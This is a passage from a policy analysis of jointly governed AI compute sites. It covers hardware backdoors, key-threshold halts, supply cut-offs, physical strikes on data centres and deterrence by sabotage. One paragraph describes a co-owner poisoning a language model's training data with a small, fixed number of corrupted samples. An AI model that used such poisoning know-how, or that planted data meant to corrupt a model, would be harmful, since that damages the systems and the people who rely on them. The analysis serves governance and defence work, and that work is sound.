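Partners who distrust each other first need to see how the security hardware works. Aarne and Petrie recommend open designs that outside experts can examine, and say existing open-source projects such as OpenTitan could be a starting point. They expect commercial security chips to be weaker, because manufacturers rush new products to market and buyers can't easily judge their security.

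An open design can still contain a carefully hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest having rivals design the most sensitive parts together, with each side justifying every choice. This matters most for the enclosure, because mathematicians can verify much of a chip's logic and software, while the science of physical protection is less mature.

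If the two sides can't work together, each could make its own security processor, and the device could run only when both processors gave the same output. Neither side could then rely on a backdoor in its own processor, because the other processor would block it. Aarne and Petrie think this duplication might raise the cost of security from perhaps 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent, which seems affordable. But either side could also stop the machine by making its own processor give a different output, which would bring back the one-member halt and the leverage it gives.

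Each side could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each has good reason to make a seal its rival can't break. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this to the guarantee processor, because a side could deliberately leave a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

Joint inspection of a single production line looks like the better solution. Representatives of each bloc would watch the factory, a body other than the manufacturer would test the chips, and customers would receive chips at random so that nobody could send a compromised batch to a particular data centre. Inspectors would have to start at the factory because checking a finished chip fully is expensive and can damage it.

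### Delays, lost keys and coerced key holders

An instant halt would turn every quarrel into an emergency. A delay gives governments time to talk and users time to move to other systems, but it also gives a host that has seized the machines more time to use them. The members could therefore set different delays for different kinds of work. Developers save the progress of a training run at regular intervals, so a pause would delay them but erase little of their work. Permission to train could expire after three days without enough messages, while hospitals and ministries that use existing models could have 60 days.

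If a sealed unit of chips detects tampering, it should immediately erase its decryption key to protect the weights. A false alarm would do no lasting harm as long as the members kept encrypted copies of the weights elsewhere and could supply the key again.

The higher *N* is, the fewer lost keys the machines can tolerate. If *N* is 4, they can keep running after five of the nine members lose their keys; if *N* is 7, after two; and if *N* is 9, they can't tolerate any losses. A six-of-nine scheme for the weights can tolerate three lost shares, but after a fourth nobody could open that copy again. Members should test their shares regularly. When one goes missing, six members should decrypt the weights inside protected hardware, encrypt them with a new key, divide that key into new shares and destroy the old copies, so that whoever finds the missing share can't use it.

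The rules for replacing keys need as much protection as the keys themselves. Each data centre would have a list of the signatures it accepts. If the host could change that list alone, it could replace every partner's key with one of its own and keep the machines running indefinitely. Changing the list should require signatures from at least six of the nine members.

A key holder acting under threat can still produce a valid signature. The Bank for International Settlements faced a version of this problem in 1939, when it obeyed a transfer order from occupied Prague. Each government could reduce the risk by dividing its key among five officials, any three of whom could sign, and stationing three of them abroad. An invader that captured the two officials at home couldn't sign a message, but the three abroad still could.

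The other members should also be able to suspend the key of an occupied country, but they need to lower the threshold when they do. Suppose *N* is 7, so any three of nine members can halt the machines. If the members suspend one key and leave *N* at 7, any two of the remaining eight can halt them. Lowering *N* to 6 keeps the requirement at three. At least six members should have to agree to each suspension, because a breakaway host could otherwise suspend its critics one at a time until too few remained to stop it.

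## When shared assets become leverage or targets

Rules for replacing and suspending keys stop one member from misusing its control over the machines. But a member that would suffer less than its partners if the project stopped can still pressure them without using a key. Outsiders with no key or shares can also attack the building with a drone.

### Which side needs the site more

The economist Albert Hirschman explained the first kind of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a study of how Nazi Germany used trade. By 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's trade. Either government could have stopped the trade, but doing so would have seriously hurt only Bulgaria. Germany could therefore ask for favours that had nothing to do with trade.

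Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye refined the idea in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They distinguish sensitivity, the harm from a break in ties before a country has time to adjust, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after it has done what it can. They consider vulnerability the better guide to power.

Partners with equal shares in a computing site can still depend on it unequally. Suppose the United States and China add a joint site with the equivalent of 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips and split it evenly. On the *Blueprint*'s figures for their existing capacity, the United States would lose 8 percent of its computing capacity if the site closed, and China would lose 30 percent. If Chinese factories could replace 80,000 of the lost chips within two years, China's lasting loss would be only 6 percent. Until those replacements arrived, Washington could threaten to close the site much more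 convincingly than Beijing could.

The United States would have to take 82 percent of the site for a closure to hurt both countries proportionately, and China would be unlikely to consider that sharing.

### Watching a hub and closing it

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe a more specific danger in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Newcomers to a network tend to join it at its best-connected points, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, the state needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's operator obey, so some states with a hub on their territory can't exploit it.

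Their main financial example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

A shared AI site would offer both opportunities. Suppose B's finance ministry uses the models of Meridian, the imaginary company in Country A, to prepare for trade talks. A's intelligence service could learn B's negotiating position by reading the ministry's questions. Sealed chips could hide the text of the questions, but the operator would still see when B's ministries were busy and how much computing each used. A could also close B's accounts.

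A dominant shareholder has weaker versions of the host's powers. Its directors see customer lists, spending plans and reports of security failures. They can also appoint managers who decline to renew a rival's contract and call it a business decision. But unlike the host, which also has police, they depend on staff to obey, and Nexperia's Chinese units stopped obeying headquarters.

A private company may also act alone. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* gives the example of Elon Musk, who could affect the fighting in Ukraine by turning his satellite internet service, Starlink, on or off. It also warns that governments could force AI companies based in their territory to serve foreign policy.

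### Eight days without Microsoft

Nayara Energy, an Indian company, runs a large oil refinery at Vadinar in Gujarat. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49.13 percent of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara because of Rosneft's stake. On 22 July Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara. Nayara said it had lost access to its email, Teams messaging and its own data without warning, although it had paid for the licences.

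Nayara went to the Delhi High Court on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, before the court had ruled.

The cut-off lasted only eight days and the refinery kept running, so the damage was small. The greater worry is that a dispute between Europe and Russia reached an Indian company through an American supplier, although India does not recognise the EU's sanctions and the United States had not sanctioned Nayara. No government is publicly known to have ordered Microsoft to act. Rosneft's stake was the reason for the sanctions and gave Nayara no protection.

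Partners in an AI project need promises from suppliers as well as from each other. A contract could require a software company to keep serving the project for 60 days after new sanctions, while a panel decides whether they apply. The supplier's home government would have to authorise this in advance, or the supplier would have to break either its contract or the law. That government would give up the ability to impose sanctions by surprise, which often makes them more effective.

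### When leverage on both sides restrains them

If each partner can hurt the other, neither may use its leverage. Just Security notes that the United States dominates AI chip design, while China has about 90 percent of the world's capacity to refine rare earths, the minerals that chips and data centres need. In autumn 2025, Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of companies already on its restricted list, and Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met on 30 October, each side suspended its new measure for a year.

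That is decent evidence that mutual leverage can restrain rivals. But the contest over chips continued, and Washington tightened China's access again in November 2026. Just Security recommends that other countries become the best in the world at some part of the AI supply chain, so that cutting them off would hurt whoever did it.

Mutual leverage fails when the two threats take effect at different speeds. A software company can cut off a customer in minutes, but a factory with six months of magnets in stock can keep running for half a year after a ban on rare earths. In a three-week crisis, only the software company's home government has any leverage.

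It also fails when one side's leverage is shrinking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A can impose a loss of 50 on B today, but B is building substitutes that will reduce the loss to 10 in two years. B can impose a loss of 40 on A throughout. A can make demands now that it won't be able to make later, so it has a reason to start a dispute early. B has a reason to stall and to hide how quickly its substitutes are improving.

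The threat of losing supplies won't restrain a government that thinks the dispute matters more than everything its rival can withhold. For example, a government that expects its rival's AI to end its independence won't be much deterred by the prospect of losing its supply of magnets.

### Whether anyone would bomb its own property

Entanglement could also protect sites from physical attack, because a state that attacked a site it partly owned would destroy its own property. This works only if the potential attacker owns a large share of what it would destroy, cannot withdraw or copy that share beforehand, and values it more than stopping its rival. Every other potential attacker must also have something similar to lose.

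A realistic stake in a shared AI site is small compared with what states spend on defence. Stargate UAE, the first phase of a larger AI campus in Abu Dhabi, will cost roughly $30 billion. A state that owned a fifth of such a site would lose $6 billion by destroying it. China's official defence budget for 2025 was about $245 billion, so the loss would be less than 3 percent of that. If the state owned half the site, the loss would be about 6 percent.

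A partner that attacks the shared machines can also spare its own. If each partner's machines stood in a separate hall, a missile might hit only one hall, so partners who want protection should mix their machines in the same rows. Mixing would not help against poisoned training data, which damages the model and leaves the machines intact. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research that an attacker needs nearly the same number of corrupted samples to poison a language model, whatever the size of the training set. A partner that supplies some of the data is well placed to include such samples.

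A co-owner that plans an attack knows the date, so it can copy the model weights and move its data before attacking. It can't remove thousands of chips without anyone noticing. It would be least willing to lose its engineers, since few governments would bomb a building with 200 of their own citizens inside. It could call them home beforehand, but their departure would give the other partners some warning. The host could also refuse to let them leave, which would make them hostages.

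The argument is weakest where it weighs the financial loss against the benefit of stopping the rival. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a scenario in which the United States alone is about to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that exceeds humans in every strategically important field. He estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. If it did, he estimates a 60 percent chance that it would sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months. These are one analyst's estimates, but a government that expected to lose nearly all its power would not spare a data centre to save $6 billion.

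Sharing a site might still prevent the attack by making the rival less afraid. If China could use the same models as the United States and Chinese inspectors could see how Americans used them, China would have less reason to strike. So access and inspection probably protect a site better than the property at risk does, but they also give a rival more opportunities to spy.

Outsiders are a separate problem because they lose nothing if the shared site is destroyed. Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, owned 51 percent of Nord Stream 1, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany, and German, Dutch and French companies owned the rest. In the summer of 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Gazprom cut the flow to 40 percent of capacity, then 20 percent, then zero, blaming a turbine dispute and sanctions. On 26 September, explosions wrecked both lines of Nord Stream 1 and one of the two lines of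 Nord Stream 2, a parallel pipeline.

German prosecutors suspect a group of Ukrainians of the attack, and Ukraine's government denies involvement. If the prosecutors are right, the attackers came from a country that owned no part of the pipeline and had lost transit fees because the pipeline let gas bypass that country. Joint ownership did not deter the attackers, and it had not kept the majority owner from idling the pipeline before the attack.

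### What Iran hit in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones directly hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), part of the American company Amazon. Another drone came down near an AWS data centre in Bahrain and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research body, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

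The strikes cut power and started fires, and the water used to put out the fires damaged more equipment. AWS divides each region into zones, each with its own power and cooling, so that customers can survive the loss of one. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. Several large banks there and the delivery company Careem reported disruptions.

The damage from Iran's strikes on AWS data centres was worse than early reports suggested. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption as localised and limited, and said two days after the strikes that recovery in the Emirates was making progress. In April a second Bahrain zone failed, which took the whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September AWS said it could not recover anything that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in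 one of the Emirati zones, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, some of them from backups. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

Foreign ownership did not deter Iran, and in Bahrain it may well have attracted the attack. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosts work for the US military there. AWS would not comment on the claim. Tom's Hardware reports that an American contractor told reporters classified work stays in facilities inside the United States, though the strikes might have affected less sensitive military data. The evidence is inconclusive because Iran was attacking many kinds of targets in Gulf states that host American bases.

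Local ownership would not necessarily have helped. In late March the Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as possible targets, including G42, the Emirati company that leads the campus in Abu Dhabi. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments, funds and firms in the region to give AI companies that aid attacks on Iran "no finance, equity, land, and energy". Under that warning, just buying shares in a project could make an investor a target.

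Iran also threatened Stargate UAE but did not strike it. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate the site, and G42 is building it with Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Nobody outside Iran's leadership knows whether these partners' involvement helped prevent a strike, and an unfinished campus is also a less rewarding target than a working one.

These attacks are weak evidence of whether a co-owner would hold back, because Iran owned no part of what it hit. They also don't rule out that an outsider would spare a site part-owned by a country it depends on. China bought most of Iran's exported oil before the war, so Iran would probably have been more hesitant to bomb a data centre that was half Chinese-owned. But Chinese ownership might make the site a target for another attacker.

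### Leaving sites vulnerable on purpose

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that frontier AI projects should stay vulnerable to rivals, whereas most owners would respond to the Gulf attacks with air defences and concrete. They expect any great power to sabotage a foreign project that is about to give its owner overwhelming power, first with cyberattacks and, if these fail, perhaps with missiles. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and reason that governments should be deterred from bidding for dominance if they all know it would provoke sabotage. They also want data centres built away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

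In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers and each generation builds the next. They want governments to discuss in advance which steps would bring which response, and they advise against hardening sites in ways that a rival could read as a drastic escalation.

A government might be safer if its data centre is exposed to attack, because a rival that can still strike later has a reason to wait. In an invented example, the rival thinks there is an even chance that the project inside is dangerous, and will know for certain in a year. A dangerous project would do the rival 100 units of harm, a strike would itself do the rival 30, and a strike today has an 80 percent chance of success. Striking now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 30, or 10 units. If the site will be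 just as exposed next year, waiting is worth 0.5 × (0.8 × 100 − 30), or 25 units, because the rival will strike only if the project is dangerous.

Now suppose the owner is moving the machines underground, so that a strike next year would have only a 30 percent chance of success. Even if the rival knew by then that the project was dangerous, the expected benefit of striking would only equal the rival's losses from doing so. The rival therefore gains nothing by waiting and strikes now, even though there is a 50 percent chance that the project is harmless. Slow, visible hardening can thus cause the attack it is meant to prevent.

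The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy applies this reasoning to shared sites. Members would first try trade restrictions, cyberattacks and other sabotage. A single member could launch missile strikes as a last resort, an option the plan keeps because a vote or an off-switch might fail if somebody had captured the organisation itself. The paper notes that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. The plan also considers installing destruction devices in the largest sites beforehand.

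If co-owners are reluctant to destroy their own machines, as the argument about protecting one's own property assumes, their threat to do so is less believable. This would be less of a problem for a small member. France, for example, has about 0.8 percent of the world's people, so a quota based on population would leave it little property to lose, but it would still have to fear retaliation from the host.

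Many critics worry about miscalculation. Analysts at the think tank RAND have warned that a government might attack too early because it misjudged its rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger. That is fair, but a site that is easy to destroy also makes it easier to act on such a mistake. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* holds that the standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to sabotage it. Members could see more of each other's work at a shared site than at two national ones, because their inspectors would be inside.

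The example also depends on sites staying exposed, and they may not. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better hardware and algorithms will probably make any such standoff temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only that it will last some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify. As the standoff nears its end, each side has the same reason to strike early as the rival in the example.

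The threat might not stop anyone, either. The RAND analysts also point out that a government loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a government determined to race would still have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow it down. Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying this by his two earlier estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will delay AI development by six months or more.

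The Gulf attacks make it harder to dismiss the further objection that a site within range of French missiles is also within range of others' missiles, and that a network Chinese hackers can enter may also let in criminals. Delaney notes that supporters of this kind of deterrence might forgo the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could see in and would not need to bomb the site. That would expose the model weights to thieves who have no interest in stability. Moving a site away from cities would save lives in an attack, but it would also remove one reason for outsiders not to attack.

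### What each protection costs

Partners can reduce most of these dangers, but nearly every remedy takes away something else they want.

| Danger | Design answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The host reads its partner's work | Sealed chips and very short logs | Harder to catch a partner that misuses the models |
| A supplier or host cuts off access | A notice period, authorised in advance, and spare machines elsewhere | Slower sanctions, and machines that stand partly idle |
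| One side's leverage wears away | Essential supplies from both sides, reviewed every year | Each side gives up some self-sufficiency |
| A partner poisons the training data | Joint checks on all data before a run | Delay, and each side sees the other's data |
| A partner prepares to attack | Notice before staff, chips or data leave | The host finds it easier to trap them |
| A rival misjudges the project and strikes | Resident inspectors and a direct line between governments | More people who could steal secrets |
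| An outsider attacks | Several sites, air defences and backups abroad | More places to guard and more copies to steal |

Backups are the cheapest protection in the table. Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) quotes a consultant who recommends contracts that let critical AI systems move to secure sites in allied countries within minutes. The receiving site needs spare machines as well as copies of the files. The copies also don't help if they are all in the same area, and AP notes that AWS keeps the zones of a region within 100 kilometres of each other.

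The cost of spare machines depends on how many sites an enemy can hit at once. Suppose the partners need 100 units of computing at all times. With four equal sites, they need a total of 133 units to survive the loss of one site and 200 to survive the loss of two, the number lost among the three Emirati zones. With eight, they need only 114 units to survive one loss and 133 to survive two. If every 100 units cost $30 billion, preparing for two losses costs an extra $30 billion with four sites and about $10 billion with eight. But eight sites need twice as many guards, and inspectors have twice as many places to watch.

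The Emirates are already considering replacing most of the single 26-square-kilometre campus with a network of data centres across the country, EnterpriseAM reports, citing Reuters. Other options include jammers, nets that catch drones, interceptors and underground halls. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a long-standing critic of building American AI data centres in the Gulf, says such measures are expensive and make the economics of building there look more uncertain.

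Air defence also conflicts with any plan to leave a site open to strikes by its members. A battery that can shoot down an outsider's missile can also shoot down a member's, and the host's soldiers would normally operate it. Members who want to be able to strike the site as a last resort would have to settle for nets and jammers, which stop cheap drones but not ballistic missiles. They would be relying on every country with ballistic missiles not to attack the site.
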